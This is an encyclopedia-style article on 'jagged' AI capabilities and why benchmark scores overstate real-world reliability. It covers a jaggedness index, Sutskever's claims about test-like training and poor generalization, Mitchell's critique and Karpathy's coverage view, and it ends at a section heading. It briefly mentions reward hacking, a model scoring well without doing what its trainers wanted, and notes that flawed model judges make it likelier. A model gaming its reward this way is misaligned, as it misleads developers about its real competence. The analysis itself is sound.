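# Jagged capabilities and the gap between AI benchmark scores and real-world reliability

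## What jagged capabilities are and how models are trained and tested

In artificial intelligence, jaggedness is a profile of strengths and weaknesses that differs markedly from the human one. A jagged model can do very hard things and still fail easy ones. The term applies mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, gives a typical contrast. Its examples of recent successes include AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing open question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet models from several companies answer incorrectly when shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them (the answer is four).

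The mathematics and mug examples may have involved different models. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner gives an older pair of examples that involved the same models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, among the best models of 2024, correctly answered around half of the questions in GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. The same models had trouble telling whether two lines in a drawing crossed once or twice.

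People cite contrasts like these as evidence for three different claims, each of which needs different evidence. The claim closest to the word "jagged" is that a model does well on some tasks and badly on others, and that the order of tasks from easy to hard is different for the model than for people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that a person's skill at one task often predicts their ability at similar tasks, but that this is not true of current AI.

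A model can also be inconsistent on the same task. Kelly and colleagues describe models that succeed on one or many attempts but not every time, and models that solve a problem but fail a close variant of it. Such models lack reliability, which means consistently correct results across repeated attempts and small changes to a task. People commonly conflate a lack of reliability with unevenness. Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence*, a post on the software company's website, defines jaggedness as whether a system performs consistently on simple tasks that people can do without special training, so the term covers both failures on easy tasks and erratic performance.

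The remaining claim is that models are less useful at work than people would expect from their test scores. Toner describes a colleague who manages the finances of a research centre at Georgetown University. The job involves using several awkward web portals, working from guidance documents that are partly out of date, and knowing whom to call or email when something needs an exception. She remarks that very little of this fits into the text a user can paste into a model, even though it is not the peak of human intellect. A model that was equally capable across tasks and consistent in its answers could still do badly at this job because it lacked the necessary information.

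Uneven ability and unreliability are different problems. A pocket calculator is extremely uneven, since it can do arithmetic and almost nothing else, but it adds correctly every time. A model that got nine in ten answers right on every kind of task, with its errors falling at random, would be even but too unreliable to run a process in which every step has to be correct. A single wrong answer about coffee mugs therefore doesn't show whether a model has a specific weakness or makes random errors. To find out, a tester has to repeat the same question and then ask about other pictures.

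### Training and testing

The rival explanations of these gaps all depend on how developers train and test models. Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. An algorithm then compares these with what did come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the correct continuation more probable. The text includes encyclopedia entries, news stories and computer programs. The Indian Express pointed out in April 2026 that such material records what people do in the digital world and contains comparatively little about the physical one.

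Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Over thousands of mathematics problems, the model becomes more likely to use methods that tend to lead to right answers. An RL environment is a task, or a family of tasks, together with its grader. In programming, an environment might consist of a piece of software with a fault and automatic tests that pass only once the model has repaired the fault.

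Those tests supply a verifiable reward, a score that a program can compute without a human judge. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called training on such rewards the major new stage of 2025. He noted that models trained this way begin to break problems into intermediate calculations, which looks to people like reasoning, without being shown how.

Graders of this kind exist for only some work. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code. Toner gives two examples of work that is harder to grade. A business strategy may take years to show results, and planning a child's summer across several camps with different dates, reviews and friends attending is not intellectually taxing but gives a grader little to compute. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* uses the same distinction to explain why code and mathematics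 have gained more from recent progress than writing or consulting. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore both draw on uneven material, for unrelated reasons. Pretraining depends on what people have written down, and reinforcement learning depends on what a program can mark.

Whether the lopsidedness matters depends on how well a model generalizes, that is, how well it performs on tasks unlike those it was trained on. A model that generalized perfectly from mathematics would not need a training environment for summer camps.

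Developers and outside researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The headline score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right on a single attempt. Readers cannot tell from this score which tasks the model failed, or whether it would succeed every time if it attempted the same task repeatedly. Researchers write the probability of succeeding on all k attempts at a task as pass^k. The score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions during the test, so the same model can score differently in different harnesses.

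A benchmark and an RL environment both consist of a task and a rule for scoring the answer, but an evaluator publishes the score, while a training algorithm learns from it. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, gave this similarity as his reason for losing trust in benchmarks. Almost every benchmark is a verifiable environment by construction, so a laboratory can train for it, directly or through synthetic data that resembles it, and he thought it inevitable that teams would build training environments similar to the tests. None of this requires contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's own questions or answers in the training data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also attributes the gap between benchmark scores and real-world reliability partly to training that resembles the tests, and adds that models generalize far worse than people do.

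### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

Before language models, researchers had already observed that computers can do well at tasks people find hard and badly at tasks people find easy. In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec (1988) wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Roboticists and AI researchers of the 1980s explained this by arguing that formal reasoning takes little computation, while seeing and moving take a great deal. Marvin Minsky added that people are least aware of the skills their minds perform best, and so underrate them.

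Moravec's paradox drew a clear boundary between reasoning on one side and perception and movement on the other. Language models made that boundary less clear. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, handled complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, though both involve reasoning.

The term "jagged" came from a field experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and eight co-authors, including Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, described in a September 2023 working paper, "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier". They proposed that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem similarly difficult. Toner explains the phrase by picturing a smooth line through all the tasks that people find about equally hard. The limit of what the model can do zigzags across that line, so two tasks that look alike to a person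 can fall on opposite sides of the limit.

To find out how this affects people's work, the researchers recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes the design and the final figures, which appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The researchers measured each consultant's unaided performance, then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write instructions for it. One set of tasks involved developing and launching a new product, and required ideas, analysis, writing and persuasion. The other was a brand-strategy case in which the right recommendation depended on reconciling a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes.

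On the product work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher in quality. Those in the lower half of the initial assessment improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 did worse. Those without AI reached the correct answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also received the overview. GPT-4 had processed the figures correctly but missed the key point in the interviews, and many consultants followed its answer.

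The result is strong evidence that workers have trouble telling where the boundary is, since the participants were experienced and the tasks were close to their daily work. It is weaker evidence about how much of that work lies beyond the boundary, because the researchers chose the brand case as a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. The experiment also measured people using a model rather than the model alone. Part of the loss on the brand case came from consultants trusting GPT-4 when it was wrong, and a consultant who ignored it would have avoided that part.

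Karpathy gave the idea its more popular name, "jagged intelligence". On 25 July 2024 he posted on X that he had come up with the term for the strange fact that the best models can solve complex mathematical problems and still fail at some very dumb ones. According to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper, and within half an hour Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before.

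Karpathy's *Jagged Intelligence* (2024) lists the standard examples of the time. A model took 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, models made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and GPT-4o counted two letters "r" in "barrier", which has three. Such examples go out of date and new ones replace them. Later chatbots, for instance, advised a man to walk to the repair shop where he needed to take his car. The post also makes a more durable comparison with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities, Karpathy wrote, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

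Examinations work because of that correlation. If an applicant came top in mathematics, an employer can infer a good deal about how the applicant will handle a spreadsheet, a set of instructions or a picture of coffee mugs, although the examination tested none of them. If a model's abilities are not correlated in the same way, even an accurate score does not support that inference.

### Measuring jaggedness

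The term "jaggedness" was widely used but had no agreed measure. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper dated 27 January, proposes one that defines jaggedness relative to people. Because no person is equally good at everything, the paper uses a population of humans as the baseline. A model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of the population, or if it is better or worse than people by the same margin at every task.

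"The same margin" needs a common unit, because a point on a mathematics contest and a percentage on a puzzle set are not comparable. The unit is the human standard deviation, the typical spread of people's scores around their average. For each task i, let x be the model's score, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation. The clipped z-score is then

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

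The fraction is the number of standard deviations the model scores above or below the human average. The max and min cut the result off at a limit C, for example 3, so that one vastly superhuman result doesn't dominate the rest. Morris and colleagues concede that any such limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a recognizable human level, such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1), and mention an alternative method that uses medians.

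The set of clipped scores forms the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J compresses the profile into one number, the standard deviation of those scores:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − m)² ]

where N is the number of tasks and m the mean of the N clipped scores. J runs from 0, for a perfectly smooth profile, up to C. Because the formula squares the deviations, a strength in one task does not cancel a weakness in another. J carries no information about how good the model is: a system two standard deviations below people at everything has J = 0, and so has a system two above. A reader needs the mean alongside it.

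Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models from 2025 and two tests. The first test, AIME 2025, is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong school students. The second, ARC-AGI-1, is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
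|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 in mathematics and (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02 on the puzzles. The authors calculate that, if human scores follow a normal distribution, the model ranks in about the top 3% of the contest's entrants and about the bottom 16% of people at the puzzles. The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 away from it, so J = 1.50. With only two tasks, J is always half the distance between the z-scores.

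For Gemini 3 Pro, the mean rises to 1.38 and J falls to 0.91. The newer model improved by about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles, its weaker task, and by 0.3 in mathematics, its stronger one, so the gap between them narrowed. J would have stayed the same if both scores had risen equally, and would have risen if mathematics had improved more than the puzzles.

The two tasks only illustrate the method, as the authors stress, and the drop from 1.50 to 0.91 is not evidence that models in general are becoming smoother. J also depends on which tasks are included. Adding a second mathematics contest on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also scores 1.99 lowers J from 1.50 to 1.42 with no change in the model. Morris and colleagues discuss three ways of drawing up the task list. Human cognitive testing supplies only ten to twenty or so categories, but success in them may not predict success in practical tasks.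 Occupational skills mean more to users, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them. A list based on what people actually use AI for would suit policymakers but would always be out of date. *A Definition of AGI* takes the cognitive approach, with ten domains, and also finds that current models have a jagged profile, strong in knowledge and weak in some more basic faculties. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also co-written by Morris, proposes a cognitive framework too.

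The choice of human baseline matters as much. The worked example takes its mathematics baseline, but not its puzzle baseline, from contest entrants, whom the authors treat as experts. Most adults would solve very few contest problems, so if the baseline were all adults, both models would probably reach the ceiling of 3 in mathematics. J would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The ceiling also hides differences between tasks once models far outperform people. A system four standard deviations above the human average at one task and ten at another scores 3 on both, so it appears smooth.

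The index J does not capture inconsistency on a single task, because each task contributes one score no matter how much the attempts vary. The authors address usefulness at work only by recommending a comparison between a model's benchmark profile and the profile its users perceive. If the two differ, users may lack the skill to get the tested performance out of the model, or the benchmark may represent real tasks poorly. The index also compares a model without tools to people without tools, although both normally work with calculators, search engines and other tools.

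Morris and colleagues also suggest that developers compute J at successive stages of training. They conjecture that more varied pretraining data might make a model's profile more even, and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards might make it less even by improving performance in particular areas. They report no such measurements and leave estimating the jaggedness of actual models to later research.

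## Sutskever's explanation that training imitates tests and models generalize poorly

Ilya Sutskever gave his explanation in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the current wave of AI research. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, when he left and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In the interview, transcribed as *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel told him that models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed and said he found the mismatch very confusing, since models did so well on hard evals (the industry's word for benchmarks).

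His example came from "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want and a model writes the code. When the user asks the model to fix a bug, it apologizes, fixes the bug and introduces another. When the user points out the new bug, the model apologizes again and brings back the old one, and the user can go on alternating between the two. Sutskever did not name a model or say how often this happens.

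### Environments modelled on tests

Sutskever suggested to Patel that reinforcement learning may make models a little too single-minded and narrowly focused, so that they can't do basic things, even though it also makes them more aware in some ways. He called the idea whimsical and did not develop it. If the idea is right, the training would be damaging abilities the model would otherwise have had.

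Sutskever's main explanation combines the choice of training tasks with poor generalization, and it doesn't require that training damage the model. Developers hardly have to choose data for pretraining, because they need all of it. In reinforcement learning (RL), they have to choose which tasks the model will practise from an enormous range. Companies have teams that produce new RL environments and add them to the training mix. A team that wants its model to look good on release will ask what training would help on the evals, and its environments will come to resemble them. If models also generalize poorly, training on these environments raises the eval scores but improves performance on other tasks much less.

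Neither condition would produce the gap alone. If models generalized well, practice on test-like tasks would improve their other work too. If the training environments covered everything that users ask for, users would rarely notice poor generalization.

Sutskever hedged most of this. His knowledge of the environment teams was secondhand ("from what I hear"), as he had left OpenAI the year before. He thought that people took inspiration from the evals "inadvertently", and that this "could explain a lot". He added that nobody yet understands what the disconnect between eval performance and real-world performance means. "Inadvertently" is an odd word here, because he also imagined researchers asking how to get better evals. He most likely meant that teams pursue good scores and narrow the model's abilities without intending to.

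The Information, a technology news site, reported that Sutskever had explained why models struggle with real-world tasks outside the evaluations, and that researchers use RL to help models ace the evaluations without improving how they generalize. The site summarized his idea fairly but presented a conjecture as a finding. Sutskever gave no data on how laboratories choose their environments. Karpathy's similar view lends him some support, but it is also an informed observer's judgement. Sutskever also had an interest in the matter, because SSI raised its money on the promise of a different technical approach.

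Patel joked that human researchers were doing the real reward hacking. Reward hacking normally means that a model finds a way to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. He then described two ways to respond if skill at coding competitions doesn't give a model good judgement about a codebase. Developers could add environments that train it to build many kinds of good applications, or they could ask why the skill doesn't carry over and look for a way of learning in which practice in one environment improves performance in others.

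### The two students

Sutskever answered Patel with an analogy about two students who take up competitive programming, in which people solve set problems in contests. The first wants to be the best, practises for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The second thinks competitive programming is cool, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Asked which would have the better career, Patel chose the second. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers gather every competitive programming problem they can find and then generate variations to get more.

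In this analogy, two students can do equally well in a contest for different reasons. A student who does well after 100 hours of practice probably owes the result mostly to abilities they already had, which will help in other work. After 10,000 hours, the result may owe more to the practice. An employer who saw only the scores couldn't tell the students apart.

But the analogy doesn't show that the other 9,900 hours were useless outside contests, let alone harmful, because the students differed before either of them began. To learn what practice does, a researcher would have to give the extra hours to only one of two equally able students. Researchers can seldom run such an experiment on people, but they can run it on a model by keeping a copy from before the training and testing both versions on tasks that the training left out.

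Patel asked what the student with 100 hours had been doing beforehand. Sutskever replied that such people have "it", which he did not explain, and that he had known one as an undergraduate. Patel then suggested that pretraining might be a free version of the 10,000 hours, with so much material that a model can look versatile without generalizing well. Sutskever agreed that the main strengths of pretraining are that there is so much data and that nobody has to select it carefully. He found it very hard to reason about how a model relies on that data. A model might make a mistake because the pretraining data happened to give the point too little support.

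Sutskever also said that more pretraining makes a model better at everything, more or less uniformly. This improvement could come from good generalization, or simply from training text that contains examples of nearly everything. The interview does not provide enough information to determine which, and observers who see only the finished model would have trouble telling the two apart.

### The argument from recent human skills

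Sutskever told Patel that the most fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel divided this into two questions, why models need so many more examples than people do and why they are harder to teach. A researcher can pass on a way of thinking to a junior colleague by talking and showing them code, without designing a verifiable reward for each lesson.

An obvious reply is that people only seem to learn quickly because evolution has done much of the work already. Sutskever's argument against this as a complete explanation has the following steps:

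1. People learn from far less data than models do, and what they learn is more robust.
2. For skills that were useful to our ancestors over many millions of years, such as seeing and moving, evolution may have given people a prior, meaning built-in knowledge or expectations that a learner has before any experience.
3. People also learn well, and become reliable, in domains that did not exist until recently, such as mathematics and coding.
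4. Evolution is unlikely to have supplied a prior for such recent domains.
5. So people probably have a better general method of learning, and not only better priors.

Sutskever starts from the premise that people are still better than models at learning language, mathematics and coding, even though, as Patel pointed out, models are already better than the average person at all three. He said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make.

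The size of this advantage depends on what counts as data. A teenager has read little but has had 15 years of sight, sound and touch, with constant feedback from acting on things. The size also depends on what counts as learning. A model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its parameters. Comparing this with a person's learning, and pretraining with evolution, makes the difference smaller. Patel suggested that pretraining might resemble evolution or childhood, and Sutskever saw some similarity to both but thought the differences were large.

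Sutskever's claim about robustness is harder to judge, and he gave no measurements for it. People often make mistakes in arithmetic and programming, and many never become competent at either. The claim is more plausible if it is about competent people and the kinds of mistakes they make. A competent programmer will introduce bugs but will seldom restore one they removed a minute ago.

Sutskever granted that human dexterity far exceeds that of robots, which need a huge amount of training in simulation. He also cited AI researcher Yann LeCun's observation that people learn to drive after about 10 hours of practice. Sutskever thought good vision explained much of this. He recalled being excited about cars at five, and was fairly sure he could already recognize them well enough to drive.

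However, his explanation of driving weakens premise 4. Cars are as recent as any branch of mathematics taught at school, yet he explained how quickly people learn to drive partly by an old ability that driving draws on. Coding may likewise draw on language, planning, and a sense of objects, causes and other people's intentions, all much older than computers. The recency of coding rules out a prior for coding in particular, but not broader priors that happen to help with it. Sutskever's conclusion leaves some room for this, since he said only that the human advantage was "probably not so much a complicated prior".

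One objection to premise 3 is that people learn mathematics with help from schooling and culture. Pupils get years of lessons in a deliberate order, with exercises and marked answers, which looks a lot like training with verifiable rewards. Generations of teachers also kept the notations and explanations that worked for their pupils, and engineers designed programming languages for people to read. People's apparent advantage as learners may therefore come partly from a better curriculum.

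Counting schooling as training raises the human total, but probably not by enough to close the gap in data. A student who read for 10,000 hours at 250 words a minute would get through 150 million words, which is tiny compared with pretraining. Models also read the textbooks in which much of this culture is stored, but they mostly lack a teacher who notices a particular pupil's confusion and chooses the next exercise accordingly. So people may need less data partly because their examples are better chosen, and not only because they learn by a better method.

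Sutskever believed that the human case proves better learning is possible. He cautioned that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think and that, if this is important, building a comparable learner could be harder. This caveat barely weakens the claim that people learn better, but it makes the reason less certain, because an ordinary learning method with vastly more computation behind each example might also generalize well. He still thought the human example pointed to some principle of machine learning, but said he could not freely discuss his opinions about it, so readers cannot examine his positive theory as they can his diagnosis.

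Sutskever did discuss one ingredient, the value function, at length. In the simple form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without having to finish the game. Sutskever thought that teenagers can learn to drive without a teacher's scores because they have a very robust sense of how well they are doing.

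Sutskever connected value functions with emotion through a case he remembered reading about, in which brain damage left a man without emotions. The man remained articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Because Sutskever retold the case from memory, it is weak evidence about how the brain works, but it does show what he had in mind, a person whose test results poorly predicted how he would manage in life. He did not think a value function was the missing principle, though. He said it only helps a model learn faster and that the model could eventually learn the same things without it.

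### Why the size of the gap does not reveal its cause

A small calculation, this reference's own and with made-up numbers, shows how test-like training and poor generalization combine. Suppose a model starts with a score of 40% on every kind of task. Training then adds D points on the tasks it covers and gD points on those it doesn't, where g is the transfer, the share of the improvement that carries over. The benchmark contains only covered tasks, while a share m of real use consists of uncovered ones. The benchmark score is 40 + D, and the average score in real use is

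(1 − m)(40 + D) + m(40 + gD) = 40 + D − D × m × (1 − g)

Subtracting this from the benchmark score gives

gap = D × m × (1 − g)

With D = 50, m = 0.6 and g = 0.2, the gap is 50 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24 points. Of the two remedies Patel described, more varied environments reduce m, and learning that carries over raises g.

| Case | m | g | Benchmark | Uncovered tasks | Real use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
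| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.2 | 90% | 50% | 66% | 24 points |
| More varied environments | 0.3 | 0.2 | 90% | 50% | 78% | 12 points |
| Better generalization | 0.6 | 0.6 | 90% | 70% | 78% | 12 points |

Halving m and raising g to 0.6 both cut the gap to 12 points and raise the score in real use to 78%, so the benchmark and real-use scores alone can't distinguish the two changes. The score on uncovered tasks can, because it is 50% after halving m and 70% after raising g. A gap of 24 points also has more than one possible explanation. It could come from training that misses much of what people do, combined with moderate transfer, or from training that misses less, combined with almost no transfer. Measuring the score on uncovered tasks requires knowing what the training left out, which is why experiments that train a model on chosen tasks and test it on others are useful here.

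Under the formula, the gap can also grow while models steadily improve for users. If m and g stay at 0.6 and 0.2, raising D from 25 to 50 doubles the gap from 12 points to 24, but the score in real use still rises from 53% to 66%. Sutskever's whimsical idea corresponds to a negative g. With g at −0.1 and D at 50, the score on uncovered tasks would fall from 40% to 35%, and the gap would be 33 points.

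Real tasks vary more than those in this example. If the uncovered tasks had been harder and started 10 points lower, the gap would be 30 points instead of 24, and 6 points would remain even with perfect transfer. Transfer is also unlikely to be the same for every task, since practice in one programming language will probably help more with another programming language than with planning a holiday.

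### The view that models lack understanding

Mitchell quotes Sutskever's remark about generalization in her essay, but she says that language models' inconsistency arguably results from intrinsic limitations of networks trained to mimic human language. She contrasts these models, which have no body, self or desires of their own, with people, who actively seek information, intervene in the world and care about the consequences of their actions. She concludes from the models' errors that any internal models of the world they may have are not like ours.

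One of her examples comes from a study by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. Their size doesn't affect the answer, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. All the models in the study did substantially worse on these versions than on the original problems. Her other example, from a 2018 paper, is a neural network that classified skin lesions accurately. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training images of malignant lesions.

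In both examples, a correct answer can depend on something that won't hold elsewhere. A network that relies on rulers will do well on any test whose photographs come from the same source, but may fail in a clinic that never uses rulers. In the terms of the formula, g is low because the network learned the wrong feature. This explains the poor generalization without a theory of understanding. The failures don't establish that the system understands nothing about lesions, or that no system trained mainly on text could understand them, since partial understanding would produce failures too.

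For Mitchell, the failures count against the idea that intelligence can be separated from bodies, emotions and caring, whereas Sutskever treats them as a sign that a principle of learning is missing, one that engineers can probably find. As Mitchell notes, he argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict the next words of texts accurately learns a world model, including people's hopes and motivations. In the 2025 interview he described pretraining data as the whole world as people have projected it onto text. He also thought it possible, though not obvious, that a model could get something like the guidance that emotions give people from pretraining alone.

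If a model needs a body or a stake in the outcome to generalize as people do, better training on text and code should leave many failures in place. If it instead needs a better learning method, a system with neither a body nor a stake could still generalize that well. Current evidence of poor generalization is consistent with both views. Mitchell's view would become harder to defend if a system without a body handled reworded and unfamiliar problems as reliably as people do, although she could still deny that it understood them.

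### Later statements and predictions

Sutskever told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He said they would keep improving but would not produce the kind of learner he had in mind, and that a great deal depended on understanding reliable generalization. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything. On 28 November 2025 he softened this forecast in a clarification on X, saying that scaling would keep delivering improvements and progress would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

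Sutskever has since said little publicly about the method. On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a partnership that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. In the announcement, Sutskever said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, he described the research as focusing on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that an investor expected SSI's first model within days, while Sutskever stayed silent. The article's claims that the model could keep learning while in use are based on outside experts' estimates and a social media post, so they aren't yet evidence that he has solved the problem.

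Researchers can test Sutskever's diagnosis without knowing his solution. If it is right, models will do worse on a new test unlike any existing eval than on an equally difficult familiar one. In the example above, a model that scores 90% on the familiar test would score about 50% on the new one. Once the new test became prominent, teams would build environments like it and scores would climb quickly, but models would improve much less at the work the test was meant to represent. A low score on a new test is not enough to confirm the diagnosis, because designers often make new tests harder on purpose.

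Sutskever told Patel that pretrained models are much alike because they learn from the same data, and that differences start to emerge with reinforcement learning. If he is right, models from rival laboratories should perform similarly on the public evals that every laboratory wants to do well on, and should differ more on tasks for which only some laboratories have built training environments.

Sutskever's explanation most clearly predicts that training a model in an environment for tax returns will make it better at tax returns but do little for its work on insurance claims. Developers would then have to keep adding environments for as long as people keep finding new uses for models. If a model trained only on tax returns also became much better at insurance claims, and at less similar work, Sutskever would be wrong about generalization even if he were right about how teams choose what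 to train on.

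## The explanation that training coverage is uneven

A model that prepares tax returns well but handles insurance claims badly may have been trained on tax returns and not on insurance claims. On this explanation, a model's performance on a task depends on whether its training covered that kind of task. Sutskever also thinks that developers choose training tasks selectively, but he takes weak performance elsewhere as a sign that the learning method is deficient. If the coverage explanation is right, the training is just incomplete, and developers can fill the gaps by training models on more tasks.

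This view is attractive because it does not require an undiscovered principle of learning. It also predicts where a model should be strong, unlike the general complaint that models generalize poorly. Its best-known advocate, Andrej Karpathy, names two causes: some tasks are easier to practise than others, and laboratories decide what to include in training.

### What a model can practise

Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, would have forecast which jobs the computers of the 1980s would change by asking whether a programmer could write the work down as explicit rules, as with bookkeeping. For current AI, he asks whether a model can practise the work. The practice environment has to be resettable, so that the model can start again, efficient, so that it can make many attempts, and rewardable, meaning that it offers a verifiable reward.

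Repairing a software fault meets all three conditions because a computer can restore the faulty program in a moment and test thousands of attempts in parallel. Negotiating the sale of a company meets none, because the other side remembers the last offer, the talks take months, and no program can calculate what a better negotiator would have obtained.

Karpathy wrote that where models can't practice a task, their ability has to come from generalization, which developers can hope for but not count on ("fingers crossed", as he put it), or from weaker means such as imitation. He expected progress to lag on creative and strategic work, and on tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

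Training coverage can be uneven even within a single occupation, such as programming. At Sequoia Capital's AI Ascent event on 20 April 2026, Karpathy said he had repeatedly asked a model to simplify microGPT, his deliberately minimal program for training a language model, and it couldn't (edited transcript in Karpathy 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). He said the code that models write often works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. He guessed that reinforcement learning includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. Models have improved at writing programs that run, which is something automatic tests check.

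This fits the coverage explanation, but it also lends some support to Sutskever's view. A person who had spent thousands of hours writing working code would usually have picked up some sense of what makes code simple, even if no one had scored them on it. The missing reward explains why the model didn't learn simplicity directly, but not why it learned so little about it from so much related practice.

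### What laboratories choose to include

Many tasks that a program could grade never enter training. In the fuller transcript, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy suggests that laboratories leave many of them out because the resulting skill would not be useful enough, whereas code is valuable and gets much attention. He sums up the pattern as some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care".

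Karpathy's evidence was that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. He attributed the improvement to a huge amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI had decided to add to the pretraining set, while many people saw it as a by-product of general progress. He hedged his explanation with "I think" and said he had seen it on the internet.

OpenAI has confirmed part of it. According to an appendix to the company's December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization, quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher (strong club players and above). The quoted passage doesn't give the number of games or compare them with GPT-3.5's data, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI added chess between the two models. It also doesn't separate the effect of the games from that of other changes. Willison's observation that no other company's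 models had shown any talent for chess as of November 2024 is more telling, because if chess skill came with general ability, the best rival models should have had some.

Karpathy's posted summary of the talk gives a rough formula for his view: a spike in capability is proportional to verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. A language model wrote the summary from his posts and the transcript, and the formula does not appear in the talk. The formula is also too strict. A product is zero if any factor is zero, but GPT-4 became good at chess, which has little economic value.

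Some differences that people attribute to training coverage are partly differences between older and newer models. In a post that Willison quotes, Karpathy compared OpenAI's voice mode, which fumbles very simple questions, with its best coding model, which can spend an hour restructuring a whole codebase. The first reason he gave for the difference was that coding offers verifiable rewards. But Willison points out that the voice mode runs on an older model, from the GPT-4o era.

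### The commercial case for more environments

If gaps in training cause the weaknesses, filling those gaps could be a business. Karpathy advised founders at the event to look for domains that are valuable, verifiable and neglected by the large laboratories. He said a company could build training environments for such a domain and use them to train an existing model. He had one domain in mind but declined to name it.

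He also thought that more work can be graded than it seems, because people can make almost everything verifiable to some extent. For writing, he imagined a council of language models as judges. This would extend reinforcement learning well beyond code and mathematics, though flawed judges would make reward hacking more likely.

The setting is a reason for some caution about this advice. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) describes an audience of more than 150 founders and researchers, and Sequoia makes its money by investing in companies like theirs. Anyone who builds environments for a living has a similar reason to blame a model's weaknesses on missing environments. Karpathy gave the founders no measurements of how much such training had improved a neglected domain or what it had cost.

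The business opportunity he described also depends on limited transfer between fields. If practice in the laboratories' own environments carried over to every other field, a start-up would have no neglected field to train for. His advice is thus evidence that an informed observer expects targeted training to work where developers apply it, but it is not evidence that the benefit will spread to other fields.

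### Gans's model of scattered knowledge

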